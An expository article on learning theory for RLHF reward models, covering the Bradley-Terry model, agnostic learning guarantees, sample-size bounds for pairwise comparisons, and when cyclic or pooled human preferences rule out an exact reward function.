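# Whether learned reward models can approximate human preferences under agnostic learning criteria

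## Reward models, human comparisons and the agnostic standard

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a response, given its prompt. Developers of large language models fit reward models to human comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The fitted scores should then agree with people's picks on new responses. Developers mainly use reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons for a reward model, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. The reward model replaces the human judges in the last step, so its errors can pass into the finished system.

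Learning theory has two standards for judging whether a learned reward model approximates human preferences. One assumes that people choose, with some randomness, according to a reward function that the learner could in principle find. The other, agnostic learning, drops this assumption and compares the fitted model only with the best function available to the learner. Agnostic learning gives a weaker guarantee, but it suits human data better because nobody has good grounds for believing that many different labellers choose according to one formula.

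### Training a reward model

Each training record contains a prompt x, the response a labeller chose and the one they rejected. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and a response y into a single number, r(x, y).

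Something has to connect these numbers to choices, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a paper of 1952. Each response has a positive strength s, and a judge picks y over y' with probability s/(s + s'). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score gives the form that reward models use:

P(y chosen over y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

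Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't affect them, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream behaviour, and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

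The formula also restricts how preferences across different pairs can relate. If y beats y' 73% of the time and y' beats y'' 73% of the time, then y must beat y'' 88% of the time, but human labellers' choices may not fit this pattern. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

To fit the scores, developers use maximum likelihood: they look for the reward function under which the choices that labellers actually made were most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

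−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

which is the logistic loss. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. Equal scores give 0.69, and a 2-point lead for the wrong response gives 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. The procedure amounts to ordinary logistic regression with the difference between two rewards as its input. In practice, Lambert reports, developers most often pass over the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

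### The object of approximation

A developer can minimise the logistic loss on any set of comparisons, even if the Bradley-Terry formula is false and no reward function could have produced those comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues therefore start with the data and distinguish two components of it.

The preference probability p(x, y, y') is the probability that a person drawn from the labeller pool chooses y over y' for prompt x. If y wins seven of ten such comparisons, the data suggest a value near 0.7. This probability may change if a developer hires different labellers. From here on, "human preferences" means p. The comparison distribution D describes how often labellers see each prompt and pair of responses, regardless of which response wins, so it changes when the developer changes the prompts.

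A value of 0.7 can arise even when no one is undecided, if 70% of the pool always prefers y and the rest never does. Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, give the example of college admissions, where a borderline applicant's fate depends on which officer reads the file. That applicant's chances are best described by a probability, but every applicant is either admitted or rejected. A reward model likewise learns from individual choices rather than from the probabilities behind them.

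The hypothesis class H is the set of reward functions from which the learner may choose, for example every function that one network can compute as its weights vary. The ranking error of a reward function r is the share of comparisons in which it scores the rejected response higher:

err(r) = E_D[ p · 1{r(x, y) < r(x, y')} + (1 − p) · 1{r(x, y) > r(x, y')} ].

Here E_D is the average over the comparison distribution, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half an error. If ties counted as no error, a function that gave every response the same score would have zero error.

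"Risk" means expected loss, and R(r) can stand for the ranking error or the expected logistic loss. The best-in-class risk is inf R(r) over all r in H. It is an infimum, or greatest lower bound, rather than a minimum because H may not contain a best function. The excess risk of a learned model r̂ is R(r̂) minus the best-in-class risk.

The choice between the two losses matters because predicting the label and modelling its probability are different goals. Kearns and Schapire draw this distinction and show that modelling the probability is harder. Applied to comparisons, their lemma shows that if a model's predicted probability lies within γ of p on all but a share ε of comparisons, its ranking error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most ε + 2γ. But a model can rank well without predicting probabilities accurately. When p is 0.9, a reward model that scores the right response 0.1 higher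 ranks the pair correctly but implies a probability of only 52.5%.

### Realizable and agnostic learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the theory of learning from examples its modern form. Valiant considered yes-or-no rules, such as logical formulas over a list of properties. The learner receives random positive examples of an unknown rule and may also have an oracle that answers questions about particular cases. A class of rules is learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm outputs, with high probability, a rule that is almost always right, whichever rule in the class is the true one and however the examples are distributed. This setting is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning because the sample may be unlucky, with a probability that later writers call δ, and the output may be slightly wrong, by an amount they call ε.

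Valiant's learner works for any distribution of examples, but the unknown rule that labels them must belong to the hypothesis class. Data that meet this condition are called realizable. Valiant's data are also free of noise, since the same input always gets the same label. Kearns and Schapire allowed random labels but still required the function that sets their probabilities to come from a known class.

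A realizable reward-modelling problem has this structure. H contains a true reward function r⋆, and the Bradley-Terry formula applied to r⋆ gives every preference probability exactly. Pukdee and colleagues observe that much of the statistical work on the Bradley-Terry model assumes that true scores exist. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, measures the error of a learned reward against r⋆ and bounds the regret of a policy that always picks the response with the highest learned score. Such bounds are defined in terms of r⋆, so they do not apply when no r⋆ exists.

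Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, removed the assumption about the target. They chose the word "agnostic", whose root means "not known", because the algorithm's designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. Their model stays close to David Haussler's 1992 decision-theoretic framework, but they focused on how much computation a learner needs rather than how many examples, which was Haussler's focus.

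Without a target, the learner's output needs some other yardstick, and Kearns and colleagues introduced a "touchstone" class for the purpose. The learner must do nearly as well as the best function in that class. The touchstone may be smaller than the hypothesis class, which sometimes makes the computation easier, but the usual choice is to let the two coincide. For reward models the guarantee then reads:

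For every distribution over comparisons and choices, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a learner that receives m(ε, δ) independent comparisons outputs a reward function r̂ which, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

R(r̂) ≤ inf R(r) over r in H, plus ε.

The number m may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ, and it must not depend on the distribution. PAC learning is the special case in which a member of the class produced all the labels without noise, so the infimum is zero and the learner's error is at most ε.

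The guarantee covers every distribution, including those in which labellers contradict one another or preferences are cyclic. But the training comparisons and the comparisons that define the risk must come from the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies once a policy trained against the reward model starts to write different kinds of responses. Kearns and colleagues also kept the assumption that examples are independent, which is doubtful for preference datasets when many comparisons share a prompt or a labeller.

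The usual argument for this guarantee assumes that the sample is large enough that, for every function in H at once, the average loss on the sample lies within ε/2 of the true risk. Let r̂ be the function with the lowest average loss on the sample. Its true risk is at most ε/2 above its sample loss, its sample loss is no higher than that of any competitor r, and the competitor's sample loss is at most ε/2 above its own true risk. Hence R(r̂) ≤ R(r) + ε for every r in H. The argument does not use a true reward function. The appendix of *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the same gap between sample loss and true risk for reward models, under a condition that holds when rewards are bounded. Some such limit is needed because the logistic loss is otherwise unbounded.

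The argument assumes that the learner can find the function with the lowest sample loss. Kearns and colleagues gave strong evidence that this is intractable in general. Even for simple conjunctions (rules of the form "A and B and not C"), no efficient algorithm appears able to find the one that disagrees least often with arbitrary labels. Developers of reward models avoid the worst of this difficulty by minimising the smooth logistic loss instead of the ranking error. For a deep network, however, no general theorem ensures that training ends near the minimum, so the agnostic guarantee applies to an idealised learner that real training only approximates.

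### Three parts of the ranking error

Even a predictor that knew every preference probability would make mistakes. Its best strategy is to name the response that most people prefer, as Kearns and Schapire point out for their own setting, and when p is 0.7 this strategy fails on 30% of occasions. The average of min(p, 1 − p) over the comparison distribution is the irreducible error. The ranking error of a learned model then splits exactly:

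err(r̂) = irreducible error + approximation error + excess risk.

The approximation error is the gap between the best-in-class ranking error and the irreducible error. It arises from having to choose from H. The excess risk is the additional error from having only a finite sample and an imperfect training procedure.

Suppose labellers split 90 to 10 on half of all comparisons and 70 to 30 on the other half. The irreducible error is the average of 10% and 30%, which is 20%. Predicting the minority choice on a 70-to-30 pair raises the error on that pair by 40 points, from 30% to 70%. If the best function in H does this on one in eight of all comparisons, the approximation error is 5%. If the learned model does it on a further one in twenty, the excess risk is 2%, and the total error is 27%.

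The agnostic standard applies only to the last 2%. A learner with a guarantee of ε = 0.02 has met it, and would still have met it if the approximation error had been 25%. Suppose the class contains only two functions, one that favours the longer response and one that favours the shorter. If labellers pick the longer response in 55% of comparisons, the best-in-class error is 45%. A learner that chooses the first function has no excess risk, even though it has learned only whether people more often prefer longer or shorter responses. The guarantee can therefore hold in full while the model remains far from human preferences. Whether the model approximates those preferences depends on the size of the approximation error, which agnostic theory by design does not bound.

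A developer also can't measure irreducible error, approximation error and excess risk separately with an ordinary test. Held-out comparisons measure only the total, 27%, and a model with 10% irreducible error, 15% approximation error and 2% excess risk would produce the same figure. Estimating the irreducible error requires several people to judge the same pair, and ordinary data seldom include such repeats. The best-in-class error is even harder to estimate, because nobody can search every function a large network can compute. A developer can enlarge the class, for example by using a larger network. If the new class contains the old one, this never raises the approximation error and often lowers it, but a richer class generally needs more comparisons to keep the excess risk at 2%.

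## How many comparisons are needed to match the best reward function in a class

An agnostic guarantee helps a developer only if they can collect as many comparisons as it requires. That number is easiest to calculate when the class contains finitely many reward functions and the loss is the ranking error.

### A finite list of reward functions

Suppose a developer fixes 1,000 candidate reward functions before collecting any comparisons. The developer wants to choose one whose ranking error is within 5 percentage points of the best candidate's, with 95% probability, so |H| = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05. The obvious procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, is to collect n independent comparisons and keep the candidate that misranks the fewest.

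For a single candidate r, the error on the sample, R̂(r), is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the true error R(r). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, limits the chance of a misleading sample:

P(|R̂(r) − R(r)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With 1,000 comparisons, a given candidate's sample error has at most a 1.4% chance of being off by 5 percentage points or more. Among 1,000 candidates, though, a dozen or so could be off by that much. The developer picks the candidate with the lowest sample error, which may be low only by chance.

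The union bound deals with this. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any candidate is off by t or more is at most 2|H|e^(−2nt²). The argument in the previous section needs every sample error to lie within ε/2 of the truth. Setting t = ε/2, requiring the failure probability to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

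For the developer's numbers, this is 800 × ln(40,000), or about 8,480 comparisons. The size of the class matters little because it enters through a logarithm, so a million candidates would need about 14,000 comparisons. Precision matters much more. Halving ε to 0.025 with the original 1,000 candidates raises the requirement to about 33,900.

### Why noisy choices cost more

If some candidate ranks every comparison correctly, the developer needs far less data. One mistake is then enough to eliminate a candidate. A candidate with a true error above ε survives n comparisons with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn), and the union bound gives

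n ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

This comes to about 200 comparisons for the same 1,000 candidates, roughly a fortieth of the agnostic figure.

Elimination doesn't work when even the best candidate makes mistakes. Suppose the best has a true error rate of 25% and a worse one has 30%. On 200 comparisons they would make about 50 and 60 mistakes, but each count typically varies by about 6 by chance, and with 1,000 candidates some of the worse ones will probably look better than the best. The random variation in an average over n comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. If the error rates are close to zero, the variation is much smaller and on the order of 1/ε comparisons is enough.

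The figure of 200 requires more than H containing the true reward function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers sometimes choose the response with the lower reward, so even the true function has a positive ranking error and the developer can't eliminate a candidate after one mistake. Because of this noise, the 1/ε rate doesn't hold in general, even when the model is correct.

The 1/ε² is also unavoidable. The previous section's example class contains only "longer is better" and "shorter is better". If labellers pick the longer response slightly more than 52.5% of the time, the wrong function matches their choices slightly more than 5 percentage points less often than the right one. Finding the right function amounts to finding which way a coin is biased, and a majority vote needs about 1,080 comparisons to do so with 95% probability. The general formula gives about 3,500 for two functions,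 roughly three times as many.

Noise-free choices do not always bring the faster rate, either. In *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016) studied consumers who compare bundles of goods and always pick the one they value more. For submodular valuations, in which an extra good adds less to a larger bundle, their algorithm uses on the order of k/ε³ examples for k goods, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it predicts reliably only when one bundle is worth at least about √k times as much as the other.

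### Classes with infinitely many functions

A reward function with adjustable real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so ln|H| is infinite and can't give a useful bound on the number of comparisons needed. But two functions that rank every pair in a sample the same way have the same error on that sample, so the number of different ranking patterns matters more than the number of functions.

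The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this. A class shatters a set of m comparisons if, for each of the 2^m ways to assign the winners, some function in the class ranks all m pairs accordingly. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. On n comparisons, with n at least V, the class can produce at most (en/V)^V patterns, where e is about 2.718. This grows only polynomially in n, whereas 2^n grows exponentially. A refined version of the union bound then gives a requirement on the order of

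(V + ln(1/δ))/ε².

A class of yes-or-no rules is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *On the Learnability of Multilabel Ranking* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) extends this result to learners that rank a fixed list of labels for each input. In that setting, a class is learnable if, for each i and j, the rules it gives for answering "does label i belong in the top j?" form a learnable class. Pairwise comparison is simpler because each comparison is already a yes-or-no question.

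Suppose the reward is linear, a weighted sum of d features r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). The sign of w · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y')) then determines the predicted winner, so each weight vector w divides the space of feature differences in two with a plane through the origin. The VC dimension of these halfspaces is d. If d feature differences are linearly independent, then for any choice of signs, some w produces them. This fails for any d + 1 differences v₁, v₂, …, because they satisfy an equation a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = 0 with some aᵢ positive (flip all the signs if necessary). If w · vᵢ were positive exactly where aᵢ is positive and negative elsewhere, then a₁(w · v₁) + a₂(w · v₂) + … would be positive, but it must be zero.

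Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward of this kind on 10,000 comparisons, using frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model that represents text with 4,096 numbers. The square root of 4,096/10,000 is 0.64, so the VC bound would allow an excess risk of 64 points even before any constants, which is worse than guessing. The bound is loose here, because the model trained on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, reached 82% accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs, so its excess risk there was at most 18 points. Another reward model had labelled those pairs, so the accuracy doesn't measure how well the model predicts people's preferences.

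If the only responses are N fixed ones to a single prompt, a reward function without ties simply orders them. Ailon (2012) briefly proves in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with an Almost Optimal Query Complexity* that the VC dimension of these orderings is at most N − 1. If each item is a point and each comparison is a line between two points, any N lines contain a cycle, and no ordering can put A above B, B above C and C above A. For 1,000 responses, the dimension is therefore at most 999, whereas counting all possible orderings gives a limit of about 8,500.

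The restriction to a fixed list matters because a language model can generate unlimited new responses. Without the restriction, a class containing every possible reward function could shatter any number of comparisons that share no responses. Its VC dimension would be infinite, and no amount of data would give an agnostic guarantee. A reward model can generalise to new text only because its class excludes most reward functions.

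### The bound for the logistic loss

Hoeffding's inequality needs a bounded loss, so the logistic loss needs bounded scores. If every score lies between −B and B, two scores differ by at most 2B, and the loss lies between ln(1 + e^(−2B)) and ln(1 + e^(2B)). The length of that interval is exactly 2B. The finite-class requirement then becomes

n ≥ (8B²/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

With B = 1, the 1,000 candidates need about 33,900 comparisons, and with B = 5, they need about 848,000. Here ε is 0.05 units of logistic loss, which isn't the same as 5 points of ranking error.

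For infinite classes, Pukdee and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach a random +1 or −1 to each comparison, find the function whose score differences line up best with these signs, and average the result over many draws of the signs. Writing Rad for this quantity, their bound on the excess logistic loss is

4 Rad + 6 ln(1 + e^(2B)) √(ln(2/δ)/n).

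Rademacher complexity can stay small even when the number of weights is huge. For linear rewards, if the length of w times the length of any feature difference is at most 2B, then Rad is at most 2B/√n, regardless of the number of features. With B = 1, about 420,000 comparisons bring the bound down to 0.05.

A related measure ignores differences too small to matter. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ only counts a set as shattered if the functions clear a threshold by at least γ in each required direction. For functions with values between 0 and 1 and an absolute-error loss, Bartlett and Long (2023), in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, a corrected reissue of a 1998 paper, bound the agnostic sample size by a constant times

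(fat(ε/5) ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

So the 1/ε² remains, but size is now a matter of how much the functions can vary at the relevant scale.

### Comparisons that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each comparison is drawn independently. Real preference data rarely meet this assumption, because labellers often rank several responses to one prompt, and each ranking becomes many comparisons. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons together, a single pass over the data made the reward model overfit, so they processed all the comparisons from each prompt as a single training item.

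Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking contain much less information than 36 independent ones. Nine responses can be strictly ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, whereas 36 independent choices could carry 36. A safe correction is to count ranking tasks instead of comparisons. If the tasks are independent, a function's average error within each task is between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies with n as the number of tasks. The developer with 1,000 candidates would then need 8,480 tasks. This correction is usually too cautious. For example, if errors on two comparisons from the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 36 varies about as much as the average of 4.5 independent ones.

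Shared labellers cause a similar problem, which more prompts cannot fix. If 40 people make every choice, a million comparisons can estimate those 40 people's preferences precisely, but the labellers are still a sample of only 40 from any wider population.

Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* that even randomly chosen pairs are dependent when they share an item. Two earlier analyses of the same problem overlooked this, so their guarantees hold only if each item appears in a single pair. Kadıoğlu and colleagues account for the dependence and prove that on the order of dN ln³N/ε² random comparisons among N items are enough to recover the direction of a linear reward. Their proof assumes Gaussian features and a true linear reward behind the choices, so it does not cover the agnostic setting.

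Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis keep the agnostic setting in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (2008). The ranking error over all pairs is a U-statistic, which is an average over all pairs from a sample of independent items. A technique due to Hoeffding reduces its analysis to the case of independent draws. If N items are split into N/2 pairs that share no item, the errors on these pairs are independent, so the usual concentration inequality applies to their average. Taking the mean of these averages over every possible split gives the average over all pairs, and this step cannot make the inequality worse. The guarantee is therefore at least as good as that from N/2 independent comparisons.

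For the 1,000 candidates, this means about 16,960 items. These form roughly 144 million pairs, but only 8,480 of them count in this argument. Clémençon and colleagues also show that rates faster than 1/√n are possible under specific assumptions about the noise. However, their items are independent, while reward-model comparisons pair responses to the same prompt. When each prompt has only a few responses, the number of prompts remains the safer guide to sample size.

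### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers can also use active learning, choosing each comparison in light of earlier answers. Ailon studied this for N items, where the preferences may contain cycles. Random sampling finds an ordering whose share of misranked pairs is within μ of the best after about N ln N/μ² comparisons. But if an application needs each item to be within a few places of its correct position, μ has to shrink like 1/N, and the guarantee requires on the order of N² comparisons, as many as there are pairs.

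Ailon's algorithm starts with a rough sort of N items that uses about N ln N comparisons. It then moves single items when sampled comparisons indicate an improvement, and splits the list into ever smaller blocks. It stops splitting a block once the current order disagrees with many of the sampled pairs inside it, because a random sample is good enough there. The algorithm uses on the order of N ln⁵N/ε⁶ comparisons to bring the number of disagreements within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. For very long lists, this is far fewer than N², but at ε = 0.05 the factor 1/ε⁶ alone is 64 million. Ignoring the unstated constant, the count exceeds the number of pairs until N passes about 8.5 quadrillion.

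The saving is also largest when some ordering fits human choices almost perfectly, and smaller when those choices are noisy. In the example with longer and shorter responses, each comparison is like another toss of the same slightly biased coin, so choosing comparisons carefully can't reduce the 1,080 needed.

Another drawback of actively choosing comparisons is that it changes their distribution. The guarantee then covers the chosen comparisons rather than the ones the developer cares about, unless the developer reweights the data. Pukdee and colleagues measure this mismatch with connectivity, the smallest ratio, over pairs of functions in H, of how much the two differ on the training comparisons to how much they differ on the test comparisons. If that ratio is low, the training data can't separate two reward functions that behave differently on the test comparisons. Their error bound grows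 as connectivity falls, and low connectivity also magnifies the harm from a class that lacks the true reward function.

In small simulations, very easy and very hard rejected responses both lowered connectivity, and low connectivity went with low accuracy. The evidence from real data is weaker. Linear rewards trained on two largely safety-related datasets reached 74% and 75% accuracy on the UltraFeedback test set, while those trained on a third dataset, SHP, which had higher connectivity, reached 78%. But connectivity should equal 1 when training and test comparisons have the same distribution, and the estimate for UltraFeedback against its own test set was about 0.0009, below SHP's 0.0015. The estimates probably reflect sampling error as well as coverage.

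### Reward models with billions of parameters

The finite-class formula applies to any network stored on a computer. Eight billion parameters of 16 bits each allow at most 2^(128 billion) different functions, so with ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 71 trillion comparisons, more human judgements than anyone will ever collect. But this number is sufficient for the worst distribution, and the formula treats every setting of the weights alike, so such a model could still succeed with fewer. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a case in which comparisons among just 80 images, which form 3,160 distinct pairs, were enough to train a network of 5.9 million parameters that performed well on a test set.

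Newer bounds are designed to use the fact that training ends at fairly simple functions. They rely on a code, fixed before seeing the comparisons, that gives some functions shorter descriptions than others. For a function with a C-bit description, C ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the union bound. A pretrained language model adds nothing to C if it has never seen the comparisons, so only the change made in reward training counts. If that change fits into one kilobyte, about 1.1 million independent comparisons ensure that the ranking error on the sample is within 5 percentage points of the true error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) uses compression in this way to obtain meaningful bounds for models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Those bounds apply to compressed versions of models that predict text, so a reward model would need its own calculation.

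A trained model is a single fixed function, so 738 new independent comparisons are enough to measure its ranking error to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, however many parameters it has. This test doesn't measure the best-in-class error, but the training loss gives some information about it. If training found the function with the lowest sample loss, the argument in the previous section limits the excess risk to the gap between test loss and training loss, plus a small sampling error.

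Developers can rarely use this limit on excess risk for large networks. A network that fits every training comparison has a training loss near zero, so the limit is as large as its whole test loss. Developers who stop after one pass usually see a smaller gap between training and test loss, but they can't be sure that training reached the lowest sample loss. Neither approach currently proves that a large reward model is close to the best in its class, so developers use measured learning curves to judge whether more comparisons would help.

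## When human preferences can be written as a reward function

Even a very large hypothesis class can leave some approximation error, because some preference probabilities don't fit any reward function. This is less serious if a reward function's scores only have to rank every pair as most labellers do, because such scores are easier to find than scores that also reproduce how many labellers choose each response.

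Suppose labellers compare three responses to one prompt and choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time. Any scores that put A above B and B above C rank all three pairs as the majority does. The ranking error is 30%, which equals the irreducible error, so the approximation error is zero. But no scores give the right probabilities for all three pairs under the Bradley-Terry model, where the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 70% preference requires a difference of 0.85, so scores that match the first two pairs put A about 1.7 above C, which implies that labellers choose A over C 84% of the time.

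Replacing the logistic function with another curve doesn't help. If the chance of winning always rises with the score difference, equal chances imply equal differences, so A must lead B and C by the same amount. B and C then have the same score, which implies that labellers split evenly between them instead of 70 to 30.

### The cycle test

Scores can match the majority preference on every pair only if those preferences never form a loop, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No scores fit that loop, because A would have to score higher than itself. Without a loop, the responses can be put in an order where every majority winner comes before the response it beats, and scores that fall along that order rank every pair correctly. Pairs that split exactly 50 to 50 don't count toward a loop, since either order has the same error.

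Matching the probabilities requires a stricter test, which Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states and proves. Write ℓ(y, y') for the log-odds that a labeller chooses y over y', so that ℓ(y', y) = −ℓ(y, y'). If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, an exact Bradley-Terry score exists if and only if

ℓ(y₁, y₂) + ℓ(y₂, y₃) + … + ℓ(yₖ, y₁) = 0

for every cycle of compared responses to the same prompt. In the example, the sum for A, B, C and back to A is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, so the test fails.

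If each log-odds value is a difference between two scores, the log-odds around any cycle sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, suppose the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. We can then give one reference response a score of zero and score any other response by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the reference. Any two such chains give the same total, because following one out and the other back forms a cycle. The scores are therefore well defined, and the difference between the scores of two compared responses equals their log-odds. If comparisons connect all the responses, the scores are unique up to an added constant.

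When labellers have compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough, because any longer cycle splits into triangles and the log-odds on their shared sides cancel. Unanimous pairs need separate treatment because their log-odds are infinite, while finite scores can only produce probabilities arbitrarily close to 100%.

A dataset with only two responses to each prompt has no cycles, so it always satisfies the cycle condition. Some reward function fits its preference probabilities exactly, but the developer's class may not contain that function. Realizability therefore requires both a zero sum around every cycle and a class that contains a fitting reward function. With nine responses to a prompt and every pair compared, the probabilities must satisfy 28 independent cycle conditions.

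Pukdee and colleagues express the same condition through the frequencies of training records. Let P(x, y, y') be the share of records in which the prompt is x, the chosen response is y and the rejected one is y'. An exact score exists if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y') / P(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y')

for every compared pair. The left side is the odds that y wins, and h is the Bradley-Terry strength, so r = ln h. Multiplying these ratios around a cycle cancels every h and leaves 1, which is the cycle test without the logarithms.

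This version reveals a kind of data that always passes. Suppose one process generates the chosen response to each prompt and another generates the rejected one, independently of each other. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities with which they produce a response, the ratio factorises with h = p₊/p₋, and the exact score is

r(x, y) = ln( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

A developer can build such data by taking every chosen response from a good language model and every rejected response from a bad one. The score then measures how much more likely the good model is than the bad one to write a given response, and it involves no human judgement.

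Human comparisons seldom arise this way, because a labeller sees two responses and picks the winner. An exact score may still exist. For example, if labellers only compare A with B and C with D, the winner and loser are not independent, because a win for A always means a loss for B. But these comparisons contain no cycle, so some scores fit them exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove a limited converse, that whenever an exact score exists, some independent process has the same preference probabilities, even if a different process produced the real data.

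### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes and reanalyses it. Tversky used five lotteries in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. He suspected that people ignore small differences in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is large. Such a person would choose the larger prize between any two neighbouring lotteries but the better chance between the two extremes, so their preferences would form a cycle.

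Eighteen students took a pretest, and eight showed this pattern. Tversky then had those eight choose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. By his statistical test, five of them made majority choices that no single order could explain. Later researchers disagreed, as Ranyard and colleagues recount. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test, and their corrected version gave a significant result for only one of the eight. In 2014 Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober used Bayesian methods and found strong evidence against a consistent majority order for six of them.

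In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober question whether cyclic majorities show intransitive preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. The adviser always chooses the nearer place, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. Preferences that form a consistent order on each day therefore produce a cycle when averaged over all three.

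Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person's choices could come from a varying mixture of consistent orders. Whenever someone prefers A to B and B to C, a consistent order also puts A above C. The probability of A over C must then be at least the probability that both of the other preferences hold, which gives

p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1.

One paper reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. In the data it tested, violations of the triangle inequality were no more common than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

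The four cases below show how this condition differs from a majority order and from an exact score. The third uses the adviser's choices, and the fourth uses those of a second adviser whom Regenwetter and colleagues invented for contrast.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Some order matches every majority | A mixture of orders is possible | An exact Bradley-Terry score exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
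| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | Yes | No |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | No | No |

Researchers still disagree about whether individuals have intransitive preferences. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) commented on the mixture approach, which assumes that a person samples at random from the mixture at each choice. Ranyard and colleagues report that, in four replications of the lottery experiment, Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of participants. They count several successful replications of Tversky's basic finding, whereas *Risky decision making* describes recent attempts that failed to reproduce his intransitive pattern. Tversky designed these lotteries to provoke cycles and chose participants who seemed prone to them, so his original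 figures don't indicate how often people have cyclic preferences between ordinary responses.

The answer matters less for reward models than for theories of rationality. The adviser is consistent on each day, but a reward function can match the adviser's majority choices only if its input includes the day.

### Labellers with different orders

The same arithmetic applies if three labellers replace the three days. Suppose one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century, and it can occur even when every voter is rational.

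Since each choice goes two to one, the irreducible error is 33%. Any ordering of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so its error is at least the average of 33%, 33% and 67%, or 44%. The approximation error is therefore at least 11 percentage points for every class of reward functions, however large. A model could represent the cycle only if it took both responses as input together instead of scoring them separately.

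Pooling can also rule out an exact score when nobody disagrees about the order. In the opening example, 40% of labellers might always choose according to the order A, B, C while the other 60% toss a coin. The earlier response in that order would then win each pair 70% of the time. The problem can remain even if every labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If half the pool has scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C and the other half is indifferent, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry score for the pool would require A to beat C 83% of the time.

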